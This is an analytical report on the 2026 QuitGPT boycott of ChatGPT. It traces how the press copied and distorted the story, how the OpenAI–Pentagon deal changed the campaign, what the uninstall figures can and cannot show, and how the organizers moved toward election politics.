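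The magazine's most valuable original reporting was its interviews. Stephen explained why he had cancelled, Simon Rosenblum-Larson described how activists had recruited one another, and the sociologist Dana Fisher, who had no part in the campaign, doubted that cancellations would achieve much without a critical mass. Public records documented the Brockmans' donation and ICE's résumé tool, but the figure of 17,000 sign-ups came from the organizers, and outsiders could not verify it.

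None of the outlets that picked up the story in the next ten days seems to have interviewed an organizer. Most readers that month learned about the people behind QuitGPT only from one magazine article or from the organizers' own website.

### Copies of the first article

Futurism credited MIT Technology Review and repeated Stephen's line about the camel's back and his answer to OpenAI's survey. It updated the participation figure to 700,000, quoted more of the campaign's website and noted that Altman had gone to the Oval Office days after Trump's inauguration to announce a $500 billion AI infrastructure project. Briefly's *Campaign Urges Users to Quit ChatGPT Over OpenAI's Support for Trump* then reposted passages from Futurism. GameRevolution also retold Stephen's story and credited MIT Technology Review.

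Other writers simplified Stephen's motives when they retold his story. Futurism left out his complaints about the product, which made the donation seem like his only reason. The headline of Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* applied his phrase "straw that broke the camel's back" to OpenAI's users in general.

The AI Report's *Freelance Developer Launches 'QuitGPT' Campaign Against ChatGPT Subscriptions* left out the politics and made the worst mistake, which was to name Stephen as the founder. Citing MIT Technology Review, The AI Report wrote that his frustration with ChatGPT "appears to have motivated the creation" of the campaign, but Stephen had learned about QuitGPT from a Reddit post. The AI Report added that its source material gave no details of the campaign's scale, although the full MIT Technology Review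 article gave both the 17,000 sign-ups and the 36 million views. The writer, whether a person or an AI, had probably seen only the opening paragraphs of that article, which are about Stephen.

Not every outlet that relied on MIT Technology Review credited it, but a small error helps trace the copying. The magazine wrote that ICE's résumé tool ran on "ChatGPT-4", but the model is called GPT-4. GameRevolution repeated the error, and so did Geo News (2026), a Pakistani outlet, in a short explainer on 12 February that named no source for it. Townhall's *Democrats Boycotting OpenAI Over Support for Trump* (2026), which relied on FedScoop for this point, correctly wrote "GPT-4". Geo News also reported that "experts" thought boycotts could work with enough participation, which sounds like Fisher's comment, though Fisher is only one sociologist. The writer may have taken both details from another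 outlet's copy, but they very likely go back to the MIT Technology Review article.

The figure of 17,000 sign-ups spread the same way. TechRadar repeated it but warned that it was hard to verify. The Indian technology site Analytics Insight also repeated it, in *AI Outrage Sparks 'QuitGPT' Movement as Users Ditch ChatGPT Paid Plans*, and gave the 36 million Instagram views only as "millions". Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC* gave 17,000 sign-ups and 700,000 "commitments" in the same sentence, and stated prominently that there was no independent proof of mass cancellations. This was unusually careful for a brief news summary, and better than several of the full-length articles.

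Old numbers also stayed in use for a long time. On 17 June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) still reported that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, a week after the campaign's website had put its total at four million. Its headline also wrongly named Brockman as MAGA Inc.'s top donor in 2025, when Crypto.com's operator had given more.

### Articles that drew on other sources

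The conservative site Townhall published its article on 12 February. It used FedScoop's reporting and the campaign's website, and mentioned neither MIT Technology Review nor Stephen. The headline used the word "Democrats", which appears nowhere in the article, and there is no evidence that the party was involved. The organizers called themselves "democracy activists", and Townhall may have assumed that people boycotting a company over Trump must be Democrats.

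Apart from its headline, Townhall's article was surprisingly neutral. It reported the $25 million donation and the résumé tool without defending either, described the administration's immigration enforcement as "controversial", and mentioned the software error that had sent undertrained ICE recruits into the field. It also quoted a long passage in which the organizers explained why they thought OpenAI was vulnerable. Futurism, by contrast, called technology executives "deeply sycophantic". Townhall's main factual error was repeating a claim from unnamed critics that the résumé tool was still in development, when ICE had begun using it in January.

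Townhall quoted the website directly, so its article helps date the organizers' edits. On 3 February, QuitGPT had written that many users didn't know about "alternative chatbots like Gemini and Claude". Townhall quoted the shorter wording found in the 17 February copy, "many don't know about alternatives", so the organizers had removed the two brand names from that passage by 12 February. Townhall also reported about 700,000 participants that day, so the jump from 17,000 took no more than two days.

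An undated Black Enterprise article, *OpenAI President Exposed As Mega MAGA Donor*, cited The Verge for the donation. It then quoted a LinkedIn video by the historian Rutger Bregman, whom it called "Bergman", and a much ruder one by the social media influencer Blakely Neiman Thornton. The article described a growing campaign to cancel ChatGPT but never named QuitGPT.

Bregman's post claimed that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from 87 to 65 percent in a year. The version quoted on the effective altruism forum gives different figures, which match Apptopia's, so the 87 and 65 percent presumably came from a different measure, such as website visits. Black Enterprise also accused Amazon's Ring of making doorbell footage accessible to federal agents and wrote that OpenAI was "doing something similar", although scoring job applications is not similar to sharing footage.

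### Coverage outside the US

South Korea produced the largest known group of articles outside the US. Ground News' *The Chatgpt Boycott Movement Spreads in the Us* (2026) credits Yonhap, the country's main news agency, with breaking the story there on 17 February. Yonhap's San Francisco correspondent, Kwon Young-jeon, wrote the article. Digital Daily, Financial News, the Asia Business Daily and the Korea Economic Daily ran the story around the same time.

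These articles probably depended heavily on Yonhap. Financial News and the Korea Economic Daily (Choi, *"I don't want to bankroll Trump"… 'QuitGPT' spreads in the US*) both attribute their opening facts to "the IT industry" on the 17th, US time, which barely identifies the source. Neither article contains an interview. They and the Asia Business Daily added mostly background, such as Apptopia's figures and the value of the Brockmans' gift in won (about 36 billion). The Asia Business Daily also noted in its photo captions that ChatGPT's weekly users in South Korea had quadrupled in a year.

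Some details changed as Korean newspapers reported the story and their articles were translated into English. Financial News called Trump a "former" president. The Asia Business Daily, which used AI translation, reported ChatGPT's share of chatbot app users as its share of the US "mobile device market". Mark Ruffalo's caption had called Brockman "Trump's biggest donor", but both newspapers quoted it as "one of Trump's biggest donors", which is easier to defend.

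In Pakistan, Geo News and The Express Tribune both published articles on 12 February. The Express Tribune ran its article under "Pop Culture & Art" and wrote mostly about Ruffalo. Neither article contained new reporting, although Geo News noted that there was no confirmed data on cancellations.

Coverage had also reached Europe by this time. Ground News' *'QuitGPT' Explained* (2026) collects six articles, including one from Portugal, and gives translated summaries of several. One repeats the figure of 17,000 sign-ups. Another calls the protest "unprecedented" and its scale "spectacular". A third refers to OpenAI's "cooperation" with the US immigration police, which goes well beyond what the government's inventory of AI tools had shown. The summaries contain nothing that MIT Technology Review or the campaign hadn't already published. MIT Technology Review published its story on 10 February,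 a day before PC Mag, which Ground News credits with breaking the news in the US.

Most of the known foreign coverage in February was short explainers and rewritten agency copy. Euronews (2026) published a longer article on 2 March, after OpenAI's Pentagon deal had given European readers a reason to care unrelated to an American super PAC.

### Politics, celebrity and consumer advice

The same few facts supported several different stories. The table compares what ten articles told their readers.

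| Article | Trump and ICE | Complaints about ChatGPT's quality | Alternatives named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurism | Yes | No | None |
| TechRadar | Yes | Yes | Gemini, Claude |
| Tom's Guide, first article | Yes | No | Gemini, Claude |
| Tom's Guide, second article | Yes | Yes | Claude, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Townhall | Yes | No | Gemini, Claude |
| Black Enterprise | Yes | No | Claude, Gemini, Confer, Alpine, Lumo |
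| Geo News | Yes | No | None |
| The Express Tribune | No | No | Claude, Gemini |
| Financial News | Yes | No | Gemini, Claude |
| The AI Report | No | Yes | None |

The Express Tribune focused on the call by the actor who plays the Hulk for people to leave ChatGPT, and didn't connect the boycott to Trump. It mentioned political donations by OpenAI executives but didn't say who received them.

Tom's Guide moved from the politics of the boycott to shopping advice. In the first of two articles, Amanda Caswell described a political and ethical protest, then suggested that readers use the occasion to ask whether ChatGPT was still worth paying for. The second article is largely a buyer's guide, useful to someone who had already decided to leave. It recommends Claude to developers and writers, and Gemini to people who use Google Docs and Gmail. It also lists Perplexity, an AI search company, among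 the three main competitors to which the organizers directed people. The organizers don't appear to have recommended Perplexity, which was not among the chatbots suggested on their website on 3 or 17 February.

The second article also has a section headed "The ICE contract controversy", although the evidence did not show that ICE had a contract with OpenAI.

Other outlets were too cautious about Brockman's donation, the best-documented fact in the story. Tom's Guide first described it as a "widely shared claim", GameRevolution wrote that the campaign "alleges" it, and the Express Tribune referred to "alleged political donations". MAGA Inc. had reported the gifts to the Federal Election Commission, as Geo News noted. This wording made the donation look as doubtful as the participation figures, which nobody outside the campaign had verified. Tom's Guide corrected this in its second article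 by citing the filings.

TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz argued that ChatGPT is harder to boycott than a soft drink or a brand of sneakers, because people have built it into their work and private lives in many ways. That is a good reason to doubt that everyone who pledged to cancel would do so. It also partly contradicts Bregman's claim that switching takes ten seconds.

### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI apparently made no public statement about the boycott in the first weeks of February. TechRadar reported that the company had not responded to the campaign. The articles in Futurism, Townhall, Geo News and Financial News contain no comment from OpenAI and don't mention a request for one, possibly because some reporters were rewriting other people's work and didn't contact the company.

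Brockman came closest to replying to the boycott when he told WIRED that month that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. But he was defending the donations, which would have drawn questions even without a boycott.

Tom's Guide wrote that the boycott was "putting OpenAI on the defensive", but the only OpenAI response its article reports is Altman's admission, about a different complaint, that the company had "screwed up" ChatGPT's writing.

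Saying nothing was probably in OpenAI's interest. A statement would have given every outlet that had copied the first article a reason to publish another, and forced the company to either defend a donation it hadn't made or criticize its own president.

### Did the coverage bring people in?

News articles could draw people into the boycott as well as inform them. Financial News and the Asia Business Daily both printed the address quitgpt.org, and Townhall quoted the organizers' case. Analytics Insight linked mid-article to a guide to deleting a ChatGPT account. Beep's Lemmy post, which used a borrowed headline, promoted the boycott more directly.

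The coverage also shortened the campaign's advice. Seven of the ten articles in the table name Gemini and Claude, but only Black Enterprise names Confer, Alpine and Lumo, which it took from Bregman. Journalists probably chose names that readers would recognize. The press therefore mainly publicized Google and Anthropic, although the organizers had made a case for smaller companies.

There is no direct evidence that this coverage produced sign-ups, and the organizers have not published figures on where their website's visitors came from. If an article about QuitGPT had brought as many visitors as the NPR story brought to Galloway's site, and one in 20 had filled in the form, it would have added about 8 percent to the 17,000 sign-ups the campaign had on 10 February. Both assumptions are generous for a short explainer on a technology site.

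It is also hard to judge the coverage's effect from the timing. The counter's jump to 700,000 closely followed the MIT Technology Review article, but social media shares probably account for most of it. The Korean newspapers were still reporting "more than 700,000" on 18 February, six days after Townhall and after coverage in several countries. Some may have copied an old number. If the number was current, the first wave of international coverage added fewer than 100,000 actions, and perhaps far fewer.

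The campaign's influence on the press is easier to see than the press's influence on the campaign. The campaign had 17,000 sign-ups and a post with 36 million views before most of these outlets mentioned it. Those numbers, along with Ruffalo's name, gave them a reason to write about it.

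## The Pentagon deal and what followed (late February to December 2026)

Rutger Bregman, the Dutch historian and the boycott's most prominent advocate in Europe, made his case both before and after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. He posted a short version on LinkedIn in late February. By 4 March, when his Guardian article came out, the deal had strengthened his case, and he told Europeans it was time to join. The Irish Examiner reprinted the Guardian article in full as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*.

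Bregman argued that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. A narrow boycott has one clear target, and an easy one asks for little sacrifice, usually because good alternatives exist. Besides Montgomery, Bregman cited as successes the Nestlé boycott that began in 1977 and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light beer. The campaigns to delete Facebook and to avoid Amazon failed, Bregman wrote, "because the ask was too big". People who left Facebook lost touch with friends and community groups and gave up their family photos.

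The comparison with Facebook is the best part of the argument. Facebook is useful because other people are on it, so it is hard to leave by yourself. ChatGPT works just as well for someone whose friends all use Claude, so a subscriber can leave without persuading anyone else.

The comparison with beer is weaker because people have built ChatGPT into their work, as TechRadar pointed out, and may have years of conversations to export. Switching is hardest for the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to pay. Bregman's "10 seconds" is about right for someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week, but that person probably doesn't have a paid subscription.

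If Claude and ChatGPT are nearly interchangeable, the boycott is easy to join but also easy to abandon. A person who leaves ChatGPT over a donation in February could return for a better model in May. The Nestlé boycott over the marketing of infant formula lasted about seven years before its organizers suspended it in 1984, so even a successful boycott of one company may need people to stay away for a long time. Bregman wrote about how to get people to leave ChatGPT but said little about how to keep them from going back.

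Keeping a boycott narrow and easy is still good advice. But Bregman didn't list any narrow, easy boycotts that failed, and without such a list the advice can't be treated as a historical law.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to loosen its limits on military use of Claude or risk losing its contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He said the changes could allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance within the US and for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human making the decision.

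On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. That night Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI had agreed to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified network, as Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* reported the next day. (Some reports date the announcement to 28 February, probably because it was already Saturday in Europe.)

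Altman said the agreement included two of OpenAI's most important safety principles. One prohibits domestic mass surveillance, and the other keeps humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon already "reflects them in law and policy", according to Local News Matters (2026). OpenAI also said it had built technical safeguards into the deal.

QuitGPT's organizers said nearly the opposite on their website. In a statement quoted by Farrant, they wrote that OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", including "killer robots and mass surveillance". They called the deal corrupt and accused Altman of putting everyone at risk for profit.

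The two accounts differ mostly over what the safeguards add to existing law. If the contract permits any lawful purpose and its prohibitions only restate existing bans in law and Pentagon policy, the prohibitions would rule out very little that the government couldn't later allow by changing the policy. Altman's remark about law and policy made that reading plausible and was a fair reason for suspicion. But the organizers stated as fact that the deal included uses that OpenAI said it excluded. The claim that the deal might not prevent those uses would have been easier to support.

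OpenAI changed the agreement within three days. On Monday 2 March Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and announced new terms. The terms prohibited using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, KALW reported. Niki Dupuis, a San Francisco resident who joined the protest the next day, still doubted that the limits were as strict as Anthropic's. By the end of the week OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for further safeguards.

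Amodei was harsher in a leaked memo from around the day of the deal, describing OpenAI's safeguards as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologized for the tone and called the assessment out of date. He was also a competitor, and less opposed to military AI than some of his new admirers may have thought. Platformer noted that Anthropic had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and that Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them.

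Dazed, a British culture magazine, asked whether OpenAI had changed the deal to protect humanity or to appease users who had uninstalled the app. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google had also signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. QuitGPT's organizers told psstpsst that Altman had admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly, and they credited both employees and the public for the changes. Both seem to have contributed, though it's impossible to say how much each did. The protest outside OpenAI's headquarters can't have caused the changes, because it took place a day after Altman announced them.

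### The new headline and demands

The organizers rewrote their website within days. In mid-February they had presented the boycott on the QuitGPT site as a "clear signal to ICE enablers". By 6 March the site's headline was "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal", according to a forum post titled *QuitGPT* that copied the new introduction.

The old complaints stayed on the page, but lower down. The introduction still mentioned Brockman's donation, Altman's inaugural gift and ICE's use of OpenAI technology. Its wording was more careful than the February slogan, which had called OpenAI's executives "Trump's biggest donors". It accurately described Brockman as the largest donor to Trump's super PAC in the latest year-end report. The campaign also asked people to press companies to switch to another chatbot, which was sensible because employees can't cancel subscriptions that their employers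 pay for.

The two new demands, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, closely matched the limits that Anthropic had defended. They were easy to explain because news stories about the dispute already described them. But OpenAI said it had already met them, so the disagreement was about whether to believe the company. That is probably why the organizers told psstpsst they would stop only when their demands were "met and verified". They didn't explain how anyone outside the Pentagon could verify how AI was used on a classified network.

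In the LinkedIn post, written before the deal, Bregman had contrasted Anthropic's refusal to build "killer drones" with OpenAI's apparent willingness to do so. He had also cited the donation and the résumé tool.

The rewrite helped the campaign reach people who had never heard of MAGA Inc., but it also confused reporters about the boycott's origins. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that QuitGPT went online shortly after Altman's announcement, although its website had been up since at least 3 February. Local News Matters wrote that the contract had sparked the movement. *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), a page by the Dutch university VU Amsterdam, similarly described millions of people responding after OpenAI began working with the US government.

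### What the app data show

The New Arab reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent on Saturday 28 February, the day after the announcement, but gave neither a source nor a baseline. The estimate appears to come from Sensor Tower, an app-analytics firm, and to compare that Saturday with the day before.

The 295 percent increase means that the app had almost four times as many U.S. uninstalls on Saturday as on Friday, so the extra uninstalls equaled about three ordinary days' worth. The percentage was reported without a count, so it can't show how many users OpenAI lost. For an app with hundreds of millions of users, this was a sharp reaction but not a mass departure, unless the rate stayed high for weeks. Some people who removed the app may also have kept paying for Plus.

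QuitGPT's organizers gave psstpsst a much larger figure, saying that uninstalls rose "almost 600%" right after the deal, which would be nearly seven times the usual number. They named no source, date or baseline, and psstpsst did not verify the claim. They may have compared a different day or used an average over several weeks as the baseline. Someone may also have doubled the published 295 percent by mistake, which would give 590. Unless the organizers produce their source, 295 percent is the figure to use.

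Claude meanwhile became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. This is good evidence that many people were downloading Claude that weekend, but it does little to show that they were leaving ChatGPT, because a phone can hold both apps. The chart ranks apps by recent popularity, not by how many people use them, so an app can reach first place with a few days of heavy downloads.

### The news or the campaign?

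The organizers told psstpsst that they had succeeded in publicizing the Pentagon deal, and mentioned the rise in uninstalls in the same sentence. Their spokesperson had been more careful in April, telling The New Arab it was "not possible to say exactly" that the movement had played a part, though the rise seemed "very significant".

The timing suggests that the news, rather than the campaign, caused most of the uninstalls. Altman made his announcement late on Friday, and uninstalls jumped on Saturday. The president had just attacked an AI company by name, so the story was already widely covered without QuitGPT's help. Some people who left gave reasons unrelated to the campaign. Simon Goddek, a biotech scientist whom Common Dreams quoted, said he was cancelling because "Companies understand one language: MONEY" and he didn't want OpenAI to profit from him if it supported wars of aggression.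 Mark Gadala-Maria, an AI consultant, was angry that Altman had expressed solidarity with Anthropic on television a few hours before taking over its contract.

As a rough comparison, the campaign's post with Mark Ruffalo, published on 8 February, had 36 million views two days later. If publicity from QuitGPT could by itself make uninstalls quadruple, they should have risen noticeably that week, but nobody seems to have reported such a rise. App-analytics firms could check their daily estimates. A rise around 9 February would be better evidence of the campaign's effect than anything on 28 February, when that effect is mixed with the effect of the news.

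The campaign could still have added to the reaction. People who were furious on Saturday morning found a website, a slogan and a list of alternatives that had been ready for weeks. Platformer reported that Reddit posts about quitting ChatGPT were getting tens of thousands of upvotes that week. One popular line was a request for "proof of cancellation", which QuitGPT's supporters had been posting since mid-February. I can't fairly put a number on the campaign's contribution, but the organizers' word "publicizing" describes their role better than "caused" would.

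### The protest on 3 March

QuitGPT called a rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for 4 to 6 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March. People chanted against "a robot war" and an "AI surveillance state" while a few apparent OpenAI employees walked past without making eye contact. Others chalked slogans on the sidewalk, including "No killer robots" and, addressed to the staff, "Quit your job!" Security guards kept the protesters off OpenAI's property.

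Platformer's reporter, who was there, put the crowd at about three dozen. An estimate of 75 has also circulated, but its origin is unclear. Both could be right, because the rally was planned to last two hours and the larger number may include everyone who came rather than those present at one moment. Either way, the turnout was small for a campaign that was claiming 2.5 million actions by the end of that week, though the protest was held on a working afternoon at a few days' notice. An anti-AI march the week before had drawn up to 500 people, according to its organizers.

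The people who came had different reasons. Perrin Milliken, who works at a climate nonprofit, was worried about data centers' use of water and electricity. She hadn't followed the Pentagon dispute closely, but the week's events had pushed her to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was most concerned that the government was trying to crush a company for refusing a contract. Rick Girling, a retired teacher and one of the few there who avoided AI altogether, said he hated billionaires. He pointed to a picture of a humanoid robot on a protest sign as the sort of thing he feared, and the reporter told him the picture was an AI-generated joke.

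Platformer found that almost everyone disliked OpenAI's willingness to help normalize military AI, but that otherwise "their politics were all over the place". Several had never needed to quit ChatGPT because they were already loyal to Claude. Platformer concluded that QuitGPT felt more like an early test of whether unease about AI could become organized politics than a coherent boycott.

That is a fair description of the rally, but a boycott needs less agreement than a political movement does. Milliken and Bellamy could cancel their subscriptions for unrelated reasons, and OpenAI would still lose $40 a month. The differences mattered more when the organizers moved on to activities that required agreement on a policy. On 21 March, QuitGPT members joined a march of nearly 200 people for a pause in AI development, which the boycott's organizers had not demanded.

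### From subscriptions to elections

In June OpenAI was reported to have filed confidentially for an initial public offering. QuitGPT's organizers responded with a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, according to Tom's Guide. A greedy algorithm takes whichever option looks best at each step without considering later steps, so it can end up with a poor result.

The boycott's plan to hurt OpenAI through the stock market made little sense while the company had no listed shares. After a share sale, OpenAI would have to publish regular accounts, and investors could react to a bad quarter within minutes. Tom's Guide doubted that enough people would leave, writing that many users would find deleting ChatGPT about as realistic as deleting Google Search. Good substitutes exist, so switching is easier than that comparison suggests, but habit may still keep many users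 from leaving.

By the summer the organizers were directing more of their effort at politicians. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that on 10 August more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. QuitGPT organized the action with the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. The students unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours the police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry.

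The crowd was about the size of the one in March, but these protesters had accepted the risk of arrest and had a partner with a national membership. The two groups described the occupation as one of many actions planned that month across more than 20 states to make politicians "Dump Big Tech". One of the students, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and the buying of elections. Wilkins called QuitGPT an "anti-AI organization". Its organizers had rejected that label in the spring, but allies and complaints like these were making it harder to avoid.

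The organizers next campaigned against Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC that Brockman and his wife had helped fund. On *Bleeding the Future*, a website that was online by 16 September, QuitGPT asks politicians to pledge to reject the super PAC's money and lets visitors look up their representatives. The organizers said they had assembled more than 50 groups, including Sunrise, Indivisible (a progressive network) and Third Act (an organization for older activists). Politicians who signed the pledge included Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York.

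In early February the organizers had invited groups to join a committee, but there was little sign that any did. They had a coalition seven months later, formed around an election campaign, which advocacy groups know how to run, rather than a consumer boycott, which mostly needs individuals.

Super PACs can't give to candidates directly, so a politician who signs the pledge usually has no check to return. Leading the Future can also advertise in support of a candidate who has asked it not to. Politicians can still condemn the spending, and Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, the campaign's sign-up form, includes that request as well. Signing is easy for someone like Markey, who has written bills to regulate AI and was never likely to benefit from the super PAC's spending. It would be harder for a candidate in a close race whom the super PAC wanted to help.

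Some of the website's claims were inaccurate or unsupported, as some of QuitGPT's earlier claims had been. It said "ChatGPT & Palantir" had built the super PAC, although the people it named were Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Marc Andreessen. It also said the boycott had inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT, which the campaign's counter of sign-ups and shares couldn't support.

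The last dated trace of the organizers' work is their sign-up form, which was still online on 24 September. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest on 20 October, lists 22 partners, including Sunrise but not QuitGPT. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) names nine groups at a demonstration against Anthropic's share sale on 19 November, also without QuitGPT. That list was incomplete, but attending would have been awkward for the organizers because they had recommended Claude all year. They may have stopped, or spent the autumn on the November elections under the Bleeding the Future name.

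### ChatGPT kept growing

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early March, according to the US television station FOX 13. On 29 September, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The second figure may include users of OpenAI's other products, so the two are not perfectly comparable, but they suggest growth of about a third in seven months. The organizers had hoped in February to push OpenAI "over the edge", but they clearly did not succeed in terms of audience size.

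The boycott may still have had an effect. Measuring it would require knowing how many users OpenAI would have had without QuitGPT, which nobody knows. Even if all four million actions on the campaign's counter in June had been people leaving for good, they would have made up about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users, a loss too small to show in such a coarsely rounded total.

Weekly users are also the wrong measure for a boycott aimed at subscriptions. Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus but uses the free version every day is still a weekly user, though OpenAI has lost $20 a month. Most users have never paid, so the total could grow even if US subscriptions fell. The total also doesn't show whether another chief executive decided against a donation, or whether losing users helped persuade Altman to amend the Pentagon contract.

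OpenAI probably has the best evidence, because it asks at least some departing subscribers what it could have done to keep them. It could count how many gave an answer like Alfred Stephen's in the weeks after 8 February and again after 27 February, but it has not published the answers.
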